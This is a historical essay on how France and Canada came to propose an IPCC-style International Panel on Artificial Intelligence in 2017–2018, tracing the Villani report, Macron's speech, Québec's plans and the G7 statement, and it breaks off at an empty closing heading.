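# Origins of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in French and Canadian AI Policy, 2017–2018

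## What is an IPCC-style panel, and why propose one for AI?

In June 2018 France and Canada proposed an international body of experts on artificial intelligence (AI), which they called an international study group. In December they announced plans for it under the name International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), as Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) reported. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The body's acknowledged model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC; GIEC in French), which assesses climate research for governments as part of the United Nations.

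### How the IPCC works

Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. The UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. According to the IPCC, the Assembly wanted a review of climate science, the social and economic effects of climate change, and possible responses, along with elements for a future climate treaty.

According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, the IPCC has 194 member governments, which agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders, nominate authors, review the results and approve the summaries. The founders chose this form deliberately, but it had a drawback. As *Origin and Design*, a scholarly chapter on the panel's beginnings, points out, it gave policymakers a direct way to influence the work.

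According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead and set the scope, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau (the elected scientific leaders) chooses the authors, seeking a range of disciplines and regions and a mix of newcomers and experienced contributors.

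IPCC authors do no new research for the report. They review existing work, giving priority to peer-reviewed research. They may also use government and industry reports, but must check the quality of those sources themselves. They use a standard vocabulary to state how confident they are in key findings.

IPCC reports go through two rounds of review. Experts anywhere in the world can volunteer to comment on the first draft. The authors then revise it and write a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, and both texts go to experts and governments at the same time. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who make sure the authors consider every comment. The authors answer each comment on these two drafts in writing, and their answers are to be published later (IPCC, 2024). Governments can then comment on the summary once more.

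The last step is a plenary session, where government delegates go through the summary line by line, in dialogue with the authors, until they agree on it. The full report receives a lighter endorsement called "acceptance": governments recognise it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each sentence. The summary takes precedence over the report. After acceptance, according to another IPCC factsheet (2024), authors may make only small edits and the changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary.

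This process is slow and contentious. The fifth assessment took six years, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* counts more than 830 lead authors and review editors who worked on it. Governments have at times opposed even the words "fossil fuel", according to *Governmental Approval*, a study of these negotiations.

IPCC reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC, 2018). They can lay out risks and options, but governments decide what to do. In *Ouverture de la 47ème assemblée plénière du GIEC*, her speech opening an IPCC session on 13 March 2018, Frédérique Vidal (2018), then France's research minister, argued that member governments can no longer claim to be unaware of the situation because they have adopted the summary themselves.

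The procedure yields six features against which to measure any "IPCC for AI":

- Governments are the members, from all over the world.
- Scientists write the reports, and governments help to nominate them.
- The authors assess existing research, in cycles of several years, and do none of their own.
- Experts and governments review the drafts in successive rounds, and the authors answer in writing.
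- Governments approve the summary line by line.
- The reports inform policy without prescribing it.

Line-by-line approval is the least common of these. Many expert committees review existing research, but few have governments approve their reports sentence by sentence.

### Proposals before the end of March 2018

President Emmanuel Macron called for such a panel on 29 March 2018, when he presented the French AI strategy. Anyone who had published the idea before then is a possible source for it. The obvious candidate is The Future Society, because it later campaigned for such a panel. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded the think tank in 2014 and developed it at the Harvard Kennedy School.

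The Future Society's texts from the months before the speech are not about an IPCC-style panel. Miailhe's *Governing the Rise of AI* (2017), slides for a September 2017 conference held by the reinsurer SCOR, covers the auditing of algorithms, their biases and the rivalry between states. That winter, Miailhe wrote in *Economic, Social and Public Policy Opportunities Enabled by Automation* (2018) that the benefits of AI had to be "better understood, supported, and governed", but named no institution to do this. On 10 February 2018, the think tank helped run a roundtable in Dubai, where almost 100 people discussed the global governance of AI. Its press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), refers to a "much needed international governance of technologies" but does not mention a panel.

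The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommends an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" explicitly modeled on the IPCC. It abbreviates the name to IPAI, the same abbreviation France and Canada used three months later. The report came out in September 2018, almost half a year after Macron's speech, but it summarizes a seven-month online and offline debate with more than 2,000 participants. That debate must have begun by about the end of February, so someone could have suggested the panel there before Macron did. The summary does not identify who suggested it or when.

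In *AI & Global Governance*, Miailhe wrote on 20 December 2018 that Macron had proposed the panel in March with the French strategy. Miailhe had every reason to mention an earlier proposal of his own if he had published one, so crediting Macron is fairly good evidence that he had not, though it does not rule out a private conversation. *Governing the Ascent of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine Diplomatic Courier, also lists "President Macron's proposal for an IPCC for AI" as a separate effort from The Future Society and the Dubai roundtable.

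French officials were working on AI policy and praising the IPCC, apparently without connecting the two. On 7 December 2017 Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament who was preparing the government's AI report, met Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist, at a parliamentary hearing. The Assemblée nationale's minutes, *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), show that they compared chief scientific advisers and national academies as ways of bringing science to politicians, but neither suggested an international panel on AI in that exchange. Vidal's speech, sixteen days before Macron's, praised the IPCC as a model of intergovernmental expertise but did not mention AI.

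Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, also drew on climate policy in 2018 when he called for more global governance of AI and cited the Paris Agreement, according to *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper by Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn for the Swiss think tank foraus. His proposal differs from an IPCC-style panel because the Paris Agreement is a treaty between states, while the IPCC supplies the science that such treaties draw on.

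Later versions of the idea cannot have been sources for Macron, but some argue the case more fully than anyone did in 2018. In 2019, Kohler and colleagues proposed a UN panel with three working groups. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had signatories including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a "global AI observatory" on the same model. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) discusses its design.

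### The case for the comparison

The main argument for an IPCC-style panel is that governments will struggle to act together on AI while they disagree about what it can do. Miailhe, who saw the same complexity and uncertainty in AI as in climate change, wrote that an IPCC for AI would supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". Some of the missing facts are basic. Kohler and colleagues noted that in 2019 no institution continuously tracked how much computing capacity the world had and where it was.

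The history of climate policy gives this argument some support. The IPCC says its first report, published in 1990, played a decisive role in the creation of the UN climate convention. The IPCC has an interest in claiming this credit, but the convention did follow two years later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews work by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who go further and call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate and biodiversity.

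The second attraction is global reach. AI crosses borders, and a country that regulates alone may fear losing business to countries with looser rules, so Kohler and colleagues wanted a panel open to every state. They noted that including smaller economies had taken about half of the IPCC's early budget, in travel grants and training. They also recognized that a small group of decisive countries can agree faster, although the states left outside may then evade its rules. France and Canada, which started from the G7 group of large advanced economies, faced this choice between a small group and a global panel.

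It is harder to claim that the IPCC model is independent, because scientists write the reports but governments approve the part that most politicians read. Kohler and colleagues argued that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to pay too little attention to weak signals of catastrophe, and they preferred decisions by qualified majority, with one vote per country. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop whose participants liked the idea of an IPCC-like body for AI, similarly describes the IPCC as vulnerable to governments that want low estimates of risk, and its past reports as too cautious compared with the upper range of the climate models.

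The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, drew nearly the opposite lesson. It recommended deep government involvement in any UN report on AI, because that gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy. It warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might have diluted content on risk and still lack that legitimacy. The underlying disagreement is about whether a cautious statement endorsed by every government is worth more than a stronger one that some governments can disown.

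### Three objections and their replies

**AI changes faster than the IPCC can report.** An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Kohler and colleagues observed that AI moves much faster than the climate, if one compares the growth of computing capacity with that of greenhouse gas emissions. They proposed shortening the cycle to less than five years, allowing special reports on surprises, and having one working group look out for warning signs of transformative AI. The IPCC already produces special reports between its main assessments, but their summaries also go through line-by-line approval, which limits the time saved.

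The Carnegie Endowment offered a more convincing answer, proposing to split the work between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report over several years with governments closely involved, and a separate international body would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports similar advice from Pouget and Dennis, who want several complementary reports with different contributors. This meets the objection, but it concedes that one body modelled on the IPCC could not do both jobs.

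**Companies hold much of the knowledge about AI.** Climate scientists publish most of what the IPCC needs. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman wanted a panel to answer basic questions about AI, including which models exist, what they can do, and who is deploying them where. The developers know the most about these questions, and nothing in the IPCC's procedure could force them to share what they know.

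Part of the reply is that the IPCC's rules already admit industry reports. Miailhe wanted an AI panel to examine such unreviewed material more strictly than the IPCC does, because writing on AI includes a good deal of fear-mongering. Kohler and colleagues would let companies submit evidence and observe the working groups, without a vote on the final report. None of these measures would reveal what a company prefers to keep private. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The workshop report therefore also calls for a neutral repository where the industry could share information about risks quickly. This objection has the weakest reply of the three, because the reply depends on either the companies' goodwill or a legal power that the IPCC has never had.

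Climate policy can aim at a number, such as 2°C of warming, and nearly everyone would prefer less warming to more. AI has no equivalent measure, and Kohler and colleagues wrote that people do not even agree on which long-term future they want. AI researchers have also had little practice in reaching consensus on such questions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that the machine-learning conference take on this task, acknowledges that until now little had depended on consensus among researchers.

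The IPCC's work is more complicated than the objection implies. One of its three working groups deals with the physical science, and the other two with the effects of warming and the ways to limit it, where no single figure settles most questions either. Even on the risks themselves, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the IPCC as drawing together many models built by separate teams. An AI panel could likewise compare several measures of what systems can do without choosing one. To discuss which future is desirable, Kohler and colleagues suggested a wider dialogue with civil society and the public, and a secretariat to collect the ideas in a report. They did not want the scientists to decide that question.

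## Did the idea come from the Villani report or from Macron's speech?

Cédric Villani presented his report on AI strategy at a conference in Paris on 29 March 2018, and President Macron called for an IPCC for AI in his closing speech there. The conference, the national strategy Macron announced at it, and the website that carried both the report and the speeches were all called AI for Humanity. The idea for the panel probably did not come from the report, and the best evidence for this comes from Villani himself. Readers can easily credit the report with it because they find the report and the speech together, and because most of the strategy Macron announced can roughly be credited to the report.

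### The Villani mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report, and the mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani had a core team of six. Marc Schoenauer came from Inria, the national institute for computer science, Bertrand Rondepierre from the defence procurement agency, and the other four from the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) list ten cities abroad that the mission visited, from Palo Alto to Beijing, none of them in Canada. According to Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l’intelligence artificielle*, the Collège de France's account of the conference, the team also interviewed 450 people and held a public consultation with 1,600 participants.

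The report's title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on the French word *sens*, which means both "direction" and "meaning". The report mainly sets a direction for French and European public policy. The first and longest of its six parts covers economic policy and data. It recommends that the state push companies to share data and concentrate its own efforts on health, transport, the environment and defence. The second part covers research. American companies were hiring away French scientists, and the mission wanted a network of AI institutes with less paperwork and much better pay.

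The third part, on work, proposes a public body to anticipate which jobs automation will change and to test new kinds of training. Villani later called this part the vaguest in the report, because economists start from different assumptions and reach different conclusions. The last three parts deal with ecology, ethics and inclusion, and five shorter chapters cover education, health, agriculture, transport and defence.

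### Ethics and climate in the report

An IPCC for AI would have fitted best in the Villani report's part on ethics. Most of that part is about the people who build or use AI systems. It covers audits of algorithms, research into explaining algorithms' decisions, ethics training for engineers and a test for discriminatory effects. It then discusses predictive policing and autonomous weapons, and ends with a section on how to govern the ethics of AI.

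When Villani presented the report to parliament on 5 April 2018, he singled out a national institution. According to the minutes of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), the report proposes an independent ethics committee for AI, modelled on the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which advises France on ethics in medicine and the life sciences. The government had not yet decided whether to create a separate committee or add a new chamber to the CCNE. Either way, Villani wanted a body that could give opinions to the government and to citizens.

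Such an ethics committee judges whether a practice is acceptable, whereas the IPCC reports on the state of research. France could also set one up alone, but a panel like the IPCC needs other states to join.

The report does link AI with climate diplomacy, in its part on ecology. According to a summary by DREETS Centre-Val de Loire, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), the mission wanted France and Europe to put the environmental effects of AI on the international agenda. It wanted AI to feature in the initiatives growing out of the climate agreement and the Global Pact for the Environment. It also worried that by 2040 the world's need for data storage could exceed the available silicon.

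Villani's team was therefore already thinking about AI and climate agreements together before Macron spoke. But here it was discussing the energy and materials that computing consumes, and how AI could help environmental policy. In the summary of this part, the team does not propose copying the institutions of climate policy to deal with AI itself.

### Macron's speech at the Collège de France

Villani opened the conference with Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs. About fifteen experts spoke in the morning, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The programme had sessions on research, social effects and economic policy, but none on international governance. The German research minister and the European commissioner for research both spoke in the afternoon and stressed Europe's role.

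Macron spoke last and promised more than €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. Bertrand Pailhès, the official who coordinated the strategy, later gave parliament the breakdown for 2018–2022: about €700 million for research, €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy, with most of the rest going to public administration and health. Macron also announced a national research programme under Inria, with four or five institutes based at universities, and twice as many places to study AI in higher education. He wanted to open up more data, partly to help French companies grow into "champions". His last priority was the political and ethical debate about AI, for which he wanted common rules and a common understanding.

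He then proposed "un GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", as Cassard quotes him. It would create "une expertise mondiale indépendante" (independent worldwide expertise) to "measure and organise" the collective and democratic debate on scientific developments. There is little reason to doubt the wording, although Cassard's account came out a year after the event. The Élysée published a video and a transcript of the speech, to which France Alumni directed its readers, and Villani described the same proposal to parliament within a week.

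Macron named the IPCC as a model, but the panel he described resembled it only loosely. The IPCC is not fully independent of governments, and organising democratic debate is not part of its role. In the quoted passage, Macron does not say which states would join, how often the panel would report or who would approve its conclusions.

Villani shifted the idea further when he paraphrased it on 5 April. He described an international ethical reflection, carried out by a world community of experts, that might adopt "certain principles" of the IPCC. Macron had spoken of following the science. So within a week of the speech there were two versions of the proposal, one close to a scientific assessment and the other closer to a world ethics committee.

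### Who took credit for what

The case for the report as the source is that the strategy followed it closely. In September 2019 Pailhès told the parliamentary office for science and technology that the President had drawn his strategic priorities from the report. Villani, who opened the hearing, said the report had been "transformed into a strategy", with some sixty lines of actions in a spreadsheet. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2019), are good evidence that the strategy as a whole followed the report. If the panel was part of the strategy and the strategy came from the report, the panel would seem to have come from the report too.

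That does not follow, because the speech contained things that the report did not. The clearest example is the €1.5 billion. Villani told parliament in April 2018 that his team had made many cost calculations but had deliberately left all the amounts out of the report, so the figure was the government's. The government also named Inria outright as leader of the research network, which the report had only hinted at. Macron and his advisers added to the report as well as selecting from it, so the panel could be one of their additions.

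Villani's testimony of 5 April suggests that the idea came from Macron's speech. He went through the report part by part, and when he came to ethics he said that "this report proposes" the national committee. In the next sentence, he described an international effort along the lines of the IPCC as a wish that "we also heard" in the President's speech, which places him among the listeners. If the idea had been one of his own recommendations, this would have been the obvious place to say so.

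A few minutes earlier, Villani had pointed out that the government chose the option his report suggested for Inria, so he was evidently willing to say when it took up his ideas. That makes it less likely that he left the credit to Macron out of courtesy, as a member of the President's party. His testimony is about what the report recommends, so the report's roughly 250 pages could still contain a passing reference to the climate panel. Such a reference would give the report a much weaker claim to the idea than a recommendation would.

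Pailhès's remarks at the 2019 hearing suggest the same answer. He described the ethics side of the strategy at the world, national and European levels. On the national ethics committee, he said that the government was working out how to apply the recommendations of "various reports", but he did not link the world body to any report. He described that body, by then known as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, as a Franco-Canadian initiative on which "we worked in 2018" and as "this IPCC of artificial intelligence".

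Pailhès also said that the partnership would supply "une expertise mondiale indépendante" to inform democratic debate. Macron had used the same words in his speech eighteen months before. Officials had apparently kept them, so the speech, whoever wrote those words, at least set the terms in which the French government talked about the project.

In December 2020, Macron thanked Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, and called the partnership "this initiative we launched together" (*Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, 2020). He shared credit for the launch with Canada, but his remark doesn't establish which government first thought of the institution, or whether either did.

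### How the idea could have reached the speech

Villani's team could have passed the idea of a climate-style panel to the government without including it in the report. The government had first planned a four-month mission, and Villani said that the extra two months allowed his team to work "quite closely" with the government before Macron presented the strategy. Someone could have suggested the panel in those meetings. The suggestion could also have come from one of the 450 people the team interviewed. A historian could start with the report's list of their names, but the list does not show what each person proposed.

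In CEIBS's *AI, Then & Now*, a speaker who is almost certainly Villani recalls moderating several Franco-Chinese panels on AI during Macron's visit to China in January. The speaker describes himself as both a mathematician and a politician. The visit gave the two men an opportunity to talk about AI, but this account doesn't show that they did.

Villani's known views on scientific advice are mixed evidence that the idea came from him. He was clearly interested in the subject. At the December 2017 hearing with Rémi Quirion, he complained that France's own advisory bodies had too little influence and that one of them had not met for about two years. But according to the Assemblée nationale minutes, he thought that a head of government often needs someone permanently available who can react from day to day, more than a scientific council consulted at long intervals. The IPCC works in long cycles,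 which makes it very different from the kind of advice he favoured.

Another possibility is that Macron, or someone on his staff, expanded the national committee into a world body. On the day of the conference, Villani had called for institutions to provide independent ethical control of AI, and Macron wanted independent expertise at world level. Villani and Pailhès both later discussed the two bodies together, under ethics. This is the most plausible way the report could have contributed, and it would explain why Villani heard the proposal as one about ethics, but it is an inference. It also does not explain why the IPCC was chosen as the model, since the national committee was modelled on the CCNE.

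France's climate diplomacy may explain that choice. Vidal, the research minister, had opened the IPCC session on 13 March, which marked the panel's thirtieth anniversary, and had greeted the foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, among others. She described the IPCC's purpose as building a body of science common to all humanity that can inform political decisions. She presented the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement of 2015 as following from its reports.

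Vidal also praised the IPCC for showing where scientists agree, where they disagree and what they do not yet know. A government that wanted to organise a debate about AI could well have wanted the same for AI. Later that month, Vidal spoke at the AI for Humanity conference, where she discussed the appeal of public research with LeCun. The IPCC was therefore a recent topic in the government when Macron's staff were preparing his speech.

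No known document shows anyone carrying the idea from the first event to the second. Vidal and LeCun discussed how to keep researchers in public laboratories, and her IPCC speech had left AI out. Villani and the Élysée shared the same climate background, so it does little to show which of them the idea came from. That background makes the analogy easy to understand, and it means that several people in Paris in March 2018 could have thought of an IPCC for AI independently.

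Another possible source is Québec, which had its own proposal for a world agency on AI. Villani told parliament that during a visit to France by Québec's premier, Philippe Couillard, he and Mahjoubi had talked with him at length about cooperation on AI between Québec and France. Villani did not mention any discussion of a world body or the climate panel.

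## What did Canada contribute?

Québec's government had a plan for a world organisation on AI shortly before Macron's speech. Canada's federal government, which became France's partner in June 2018, apparently had no such plan. Its national AI strategy paid for researchers and institutes, and its G7 presidency had produced a joint statement on AI and the promise of a conference. All this made Canada a natural partner for France, but no known Canadian document from before the speech proposes a panel modelled on the IPCC.

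### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

The federal government announced the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in its budget of 22 March 2017, about a year before Macron announced the French strategy. According to the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the budget proposed C$125 million, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) in Toronto would manage. This was much less than the €1.5 billion Macron later promised, and the Canadian strategy was narrower, focusing mainly on research and talent.

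The main purpose of Canada's national AI strategy was to stop researchers from leaving. In March 2013 Google had bought a year-old startup that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had founded with two graduate students, and other American companies then began hiring professors and students from Canada. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* describes how university administrators and company executives responded by lobbying the government for money. Villani's mission also worried about French scientists leaving.

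The goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* include a larger number of outstanding researchers and graduates, and connected centres of excellence. CIFAR worked with three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The strategy also created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes as a way to attract leading researchers to Canadian universities and keep them there.

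Through a smaller programme, AI & Society, CIFAR invited international teams from several disciplines to propose research workshops on the effects of AI. It also ran "Policy Labs" in Ottawa and the provincial capitals, where public servants considered what AI would mean for policy in the medium term. This programme was the part of the strategy closest to an expert panel, because it brought researchers and officials together. But the officials were Canadian, and such workshops do not produce an agreed assessment of the research.

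The strategy did not propose an international panel. CIFAR did not claim the idea when it welcomed the plan for an international study group in June 2018. *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (CIFAR, 2018) credits Trudeau and Macron, and says only that their announcement built on Canada's record in AI research. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) calls the panel an outcome of the joint statement. It also lists the strategy among the background facts, which could suggest that the strategy led to the panel, but it describes the strategy's purpose as keeping and attracting academic talent.

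The strategy did supply standing and contacts. By June 2018 CIFAR was working on AI and its effects on society with the Centre national de la recherche scientifique, France's largest public research body, and with the British research funding agency. Canada and France were also linked through some of the field's best-known scientists. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and the Frenchman Yann LeCun had become famous together for their work on neural networks.

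Villani already admired Canada while he was preparing his report. At the parliamentary hearing of 7 December 2017, he said that it had become prominent in AI within a few years and had attracted hundreds of millions of dollars of public and private money. He thought its image had mattered a great deal. In the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, he says, admitting to some caricature, that Canada was seen as being as free as the United States and as concerned with ethics and the public good as Europe. That reputation made Canada an obvious partner for a body on responsible AI, whoever had the idea.

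### Québec's world organisation

On 21 March 2018, eight days before Macron's speech, Québec's cabinet approved up to C$5 million to create an "Organisation mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle" with its seat in Montréal (Decree 354-2018, Gazette officielle du Québec, 2018). The recipient was Montréal International, a non-profit company that works to attract international organisations to the city. The provincial budget of 27 March included the same sum.

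The new organisation would have been a forum where members could reach a consensus on the norms and practices that should govern AI. The decree's preamble does not specify whether the members would be states, companies or researchers. Agreeing on norms is closer to the work of a standards organisation, or to the ethical reflection that Villani understood Macron to be proposing, than to the work of the IPCC.

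The reasons given in the decree are largely about Montréal, which the government wanted to confirm as an international centre for AI. The decree does not record who first thought of the organisation. In Montréal International's *New measures to expand international talent pool*, the company's president, Hubert Bolduc, said the new organisation would join 65 others already in the city. On the day of the AI decree, the cabinet also gave Montréal International up to C$4 million to set up a French-speaking network for LGBT rights. The AI organisation therefore looks like part of a wider policy of bringing international headquarters to Montréal, and its backers may have chosen the location before designing the institution.

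The plan reached Villani's team in time for its report. At the end of their part on ethics, Villani and colleagues write that Québec "vient de proposer" (has just proposed) a world agency, which Montréal could host as it hosts the anti-doping agency. This is almost certainly the organisation in the decree. The comparison is about location, and nothing in the sentence suggests that the AI agency would have tested or punished anyone. The World Anti-Doping Agency has been based in Montréal since 2001, and in November 2017 its board decided to keep it there until 2031, according to the Government of Canada's *Déclaration des ministres Marc Garneau et Kent Hehr* (2017).

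The same passage mentions an international reflection on AI at UNESCO and suggests a European network of national ethics committees. The team said briefly that all such efforts, including Québec's and UNESCO's plans, could be encouraged. It did not list an IPCC for AI among these projects, which is further evidence that the idea did not come from its report.

It is less clear how the team learned of the plan. Villani's mission formally ended on 8 March, almost two weeks before the decree, and the Gazette did not print the decree until 11 April. So the team either heard of the plan before the cabinet approved it or added the sentence late. The team may have learned of it through Premier Couillard's talk with Villani and Mahjoubi in France.

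Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist, is another possibility, but he did not bring up a world agency at the December hearing. He spoke about Bengio's research group, the investment it had drawn from Google, Amazon and Facebook, and the difficulty of keeping young researchers in universities. He also wanted to understand how AI would change law, health care and public safety. He left for a meeting at the OECD before Villani presented his mission's interim findings.

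Villani and Quirion had also talked privately the day before, and they agreed to stay in touch. At the hearing, Villani repeated only one remark about AI from that conversation, a comparison of Bengio's fame in Québec with Céline Dion's. Quirion (2018), a set of slides from June 2018, included an "Organisation mondiale de l'IA" in a picture of Québec's AI sector, so Quirion knew of the project by then, but the slides are too late to show that he told Villani about it in December.

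Macron could have taken the general idea of a world body for AI from Québec. The timing allows it, and someone in Paris who knew that Québec wanted such an organisation might well have thought that France should propose its own. But there is no sign that the comparison with the climate panel came from Québec. Macron wanted independent expertise on the model of the IPCC, and the decree includes neither the independent expertise nor the IPCC model. Villani, who knew of both proposals, told parliament about the President's without connecting it to Québec's.

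### The observatory and the Montréal Declaration

Québec was planning a second institution at the same time, with a purpose closer to scientific assessment. On 27 March 2018 the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funder, and the Université de Montréal held a workshop on a world observatory of the social impacts of AI. Nearly a hundred people attended, according to the Government of Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018). The organisers intended to consider the new international organisation when designing the observatory, so they regarded the two as separate projects.

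The observatory opened in December 2018, led by Université Laval. According to the university's *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018), it grew out of a call for proposals that Quirion and the research funder issued that May. The observatory was a coalition of universities, companies and other groups, so even this project lacked the line-by-line government approval that distinguishes the IPCC.

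The Montréal Declaration on the responsible development of AI is mainly background here. Its organisers presented a draft preamble at a forum in Montréal in November 2017, then consulted the public in workshops and libraries across Québec. The provincial government described the observatory as following from that forum. The declaration concerns how people should develop AI, the same subject the world organisation's members would have discussed. It gave Montréal a claim to host such discussions, but it is a statement of principles and does not explain where the idea of an expert panel came from.

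Québec's C$5 million eventually supported the Franco-Canadian project. The federal government added up to C$10 million over five years, and together they funded a centre of expertise in Montréal, which opened on 15 June 2020 to support the Global Partnership on AI. By then officials were describing Québec's grant more loosely. The Government of Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* gives its purpose as the "creation or attraction" of an international AI organisation, whereas the decree had been about creating one particular organisation. The new wording makes the 2020 centre look like it fulfilled the 2018 plan. It shows that the two projects later merged, but this is weak evidence that one began as the other.

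### AI on the G7 agenda

As G7 president, Canada introduced AI as part of the group's discussions about work. The employment and innovation ministers met in Montréal on 27 and 28 March 2018 under the theme "Preparing for jobs of the future". The meeting opened on the same day as the observatory workshop and the Québec budget, and closed the day before Macron's speech. Besides AI, the ministers discussed retraining, women's pay and help for small companies.

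Canada secured a separate statement on AI (the G7 Innovation Ministers' Statement on Artificial Intelligence) and a conference to follow it up. Japan had already begun the G7's debate on AI at a ministerial meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, and Italy continued it in Turin in 2017. The German government's digital policy site, de.digital (2018), described the Montréal meeting as building on the work of both.

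The statement is an annex to the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018). It aims for economic growth from AI, public trust in it, and the inclusion of groups that might otherwise miss its benefits. Much of the text favours business. The ministers opposed unjustified requirements to store data in a particular country, and requirements to hand over source code before selling mass-market software. They supported voluntary, industry-led technical standards. On trust, they wanted respect for privacy, accountability for AI systems, and efforts to prevent harmful misuse.

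In the statement, the ministers promised to encourage research on ethics and on bias in data, and to discuss the results with companies, community groups and other governments. The OECD would support these discussions. Canada would host a multistakeholder conference of governments, companies and researchers in the autumn, and a temporary working group would help prepare it. The ministers did not propose a panel or any other permanent body to review the research, and they did not mention the IPCC.

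France was one of the seven countries that agreed to this, one day before its president called for an IPCC for AI. The statement fits better with a French proposal that Canada took up later than with a joint plan that already existed in March, since the Montréal meeting would have been a convenient place to announce such a plan. France and Canada may have had one and left it out of the statement because the other five countries would have had to agree to the text.

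The conference took place in Montréal on 6 December 2018 with about 150 participants, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced the panel's mandate there. The G7 presidency provided an occasion to launch the plan, although the ministers had agreed to the conference for other reasons.

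Canada's clearest contribution to the joint statement is the phrase "human-centric". In March the ministers wrote that they sought to build on "the common vision of human-centric AI", which they said required care in developing and deploying the technology. In June, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reaffirmed the ministers' statement by name and promoted "a vision of human-centric artificial intelligence".

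The G7 ministers had used the phrase before Canada's presidency, when they expressed "a vision of human-centric AI for innovation and economic growth" in Turin in 2017. France and Canada kept innovation and economic growth and added inclusion and diversity, which the Montréal ministers had discussed. The two governments also put human rights first in the list. The March statement calls privacy "a fundamental value" but does not mention human rights, so France and Canada must have added them during the ten weeks between the Montréal meeting and the joint statement.

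## What did the June 2018 statement create, and how much of the climate model did it keep?

The Canada–France Statement of 7 June 2018 called for an international panel on AI, but the two countries promised only to create a task force to design it. They kept the IPCC's basic task of having experts analyse research for governments. But they put government experts at the centre of the panel and wanted it to help promote AI as well as study it. By December they had dropped the promise that it would work independently.

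### From Paris to Ottawa

Trudeau visited Macron in Paris on 16 April 2018, eighteen days after the speech at the Collège de France. In *Prime Minister Trudeau delivers remarks with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris*, Trudeau (2018) spoke first about climate, trade and culture, and said a few sentences about AI near the end. He wanted "a robust ethical framework" and help for workers to adapt. He said the two countries intended to develop a joint initiative "over the next few years" to start and lead a conversation about these issues.

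Trudeau announced that France and Canada had agreed to work together on AI, but the two governments had either not settled or not disclosed what form this would take. He did not describe the initiative as a panel or compare it with the IPCC, although climate policy took up a large part of the same remarks because he and Macron had just agreed on a climate and environment partnership. Macron may have been more specific in his own remarks or in private.

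Seven weeks later, France and Canada had a signed statement. Macron visited Ottawa on 6 and 7 June, just before the G7 summit. In *French President Emmanuel Macron to visit Canada*, the French Embassy in Canada presents his talks there as a continuation of the April exchanges. Neither government's announcement of the visit describes how officials drafted the statement between April and June. Macron also met Premier Couillard, whose cabinet had approved money for a world AI organisation in March, but the embassy does not say what they discussed.

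AI was a small part of the visit. The Prime Minister of Canada (2018) also announced a fund of just over C$120 million for companies expanding across the Atlantic, a joint council of ministers and a declaration on multilateralism. At the press conference, according to the National Observer (2018), reporters mostly asked how the two leaders would handle President Trump, who had just put tariffs on their steel and aluminium. The plan for a new international body suited both leaders, who wanted to show that countries could still cooperate.

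### What the two governments agreed

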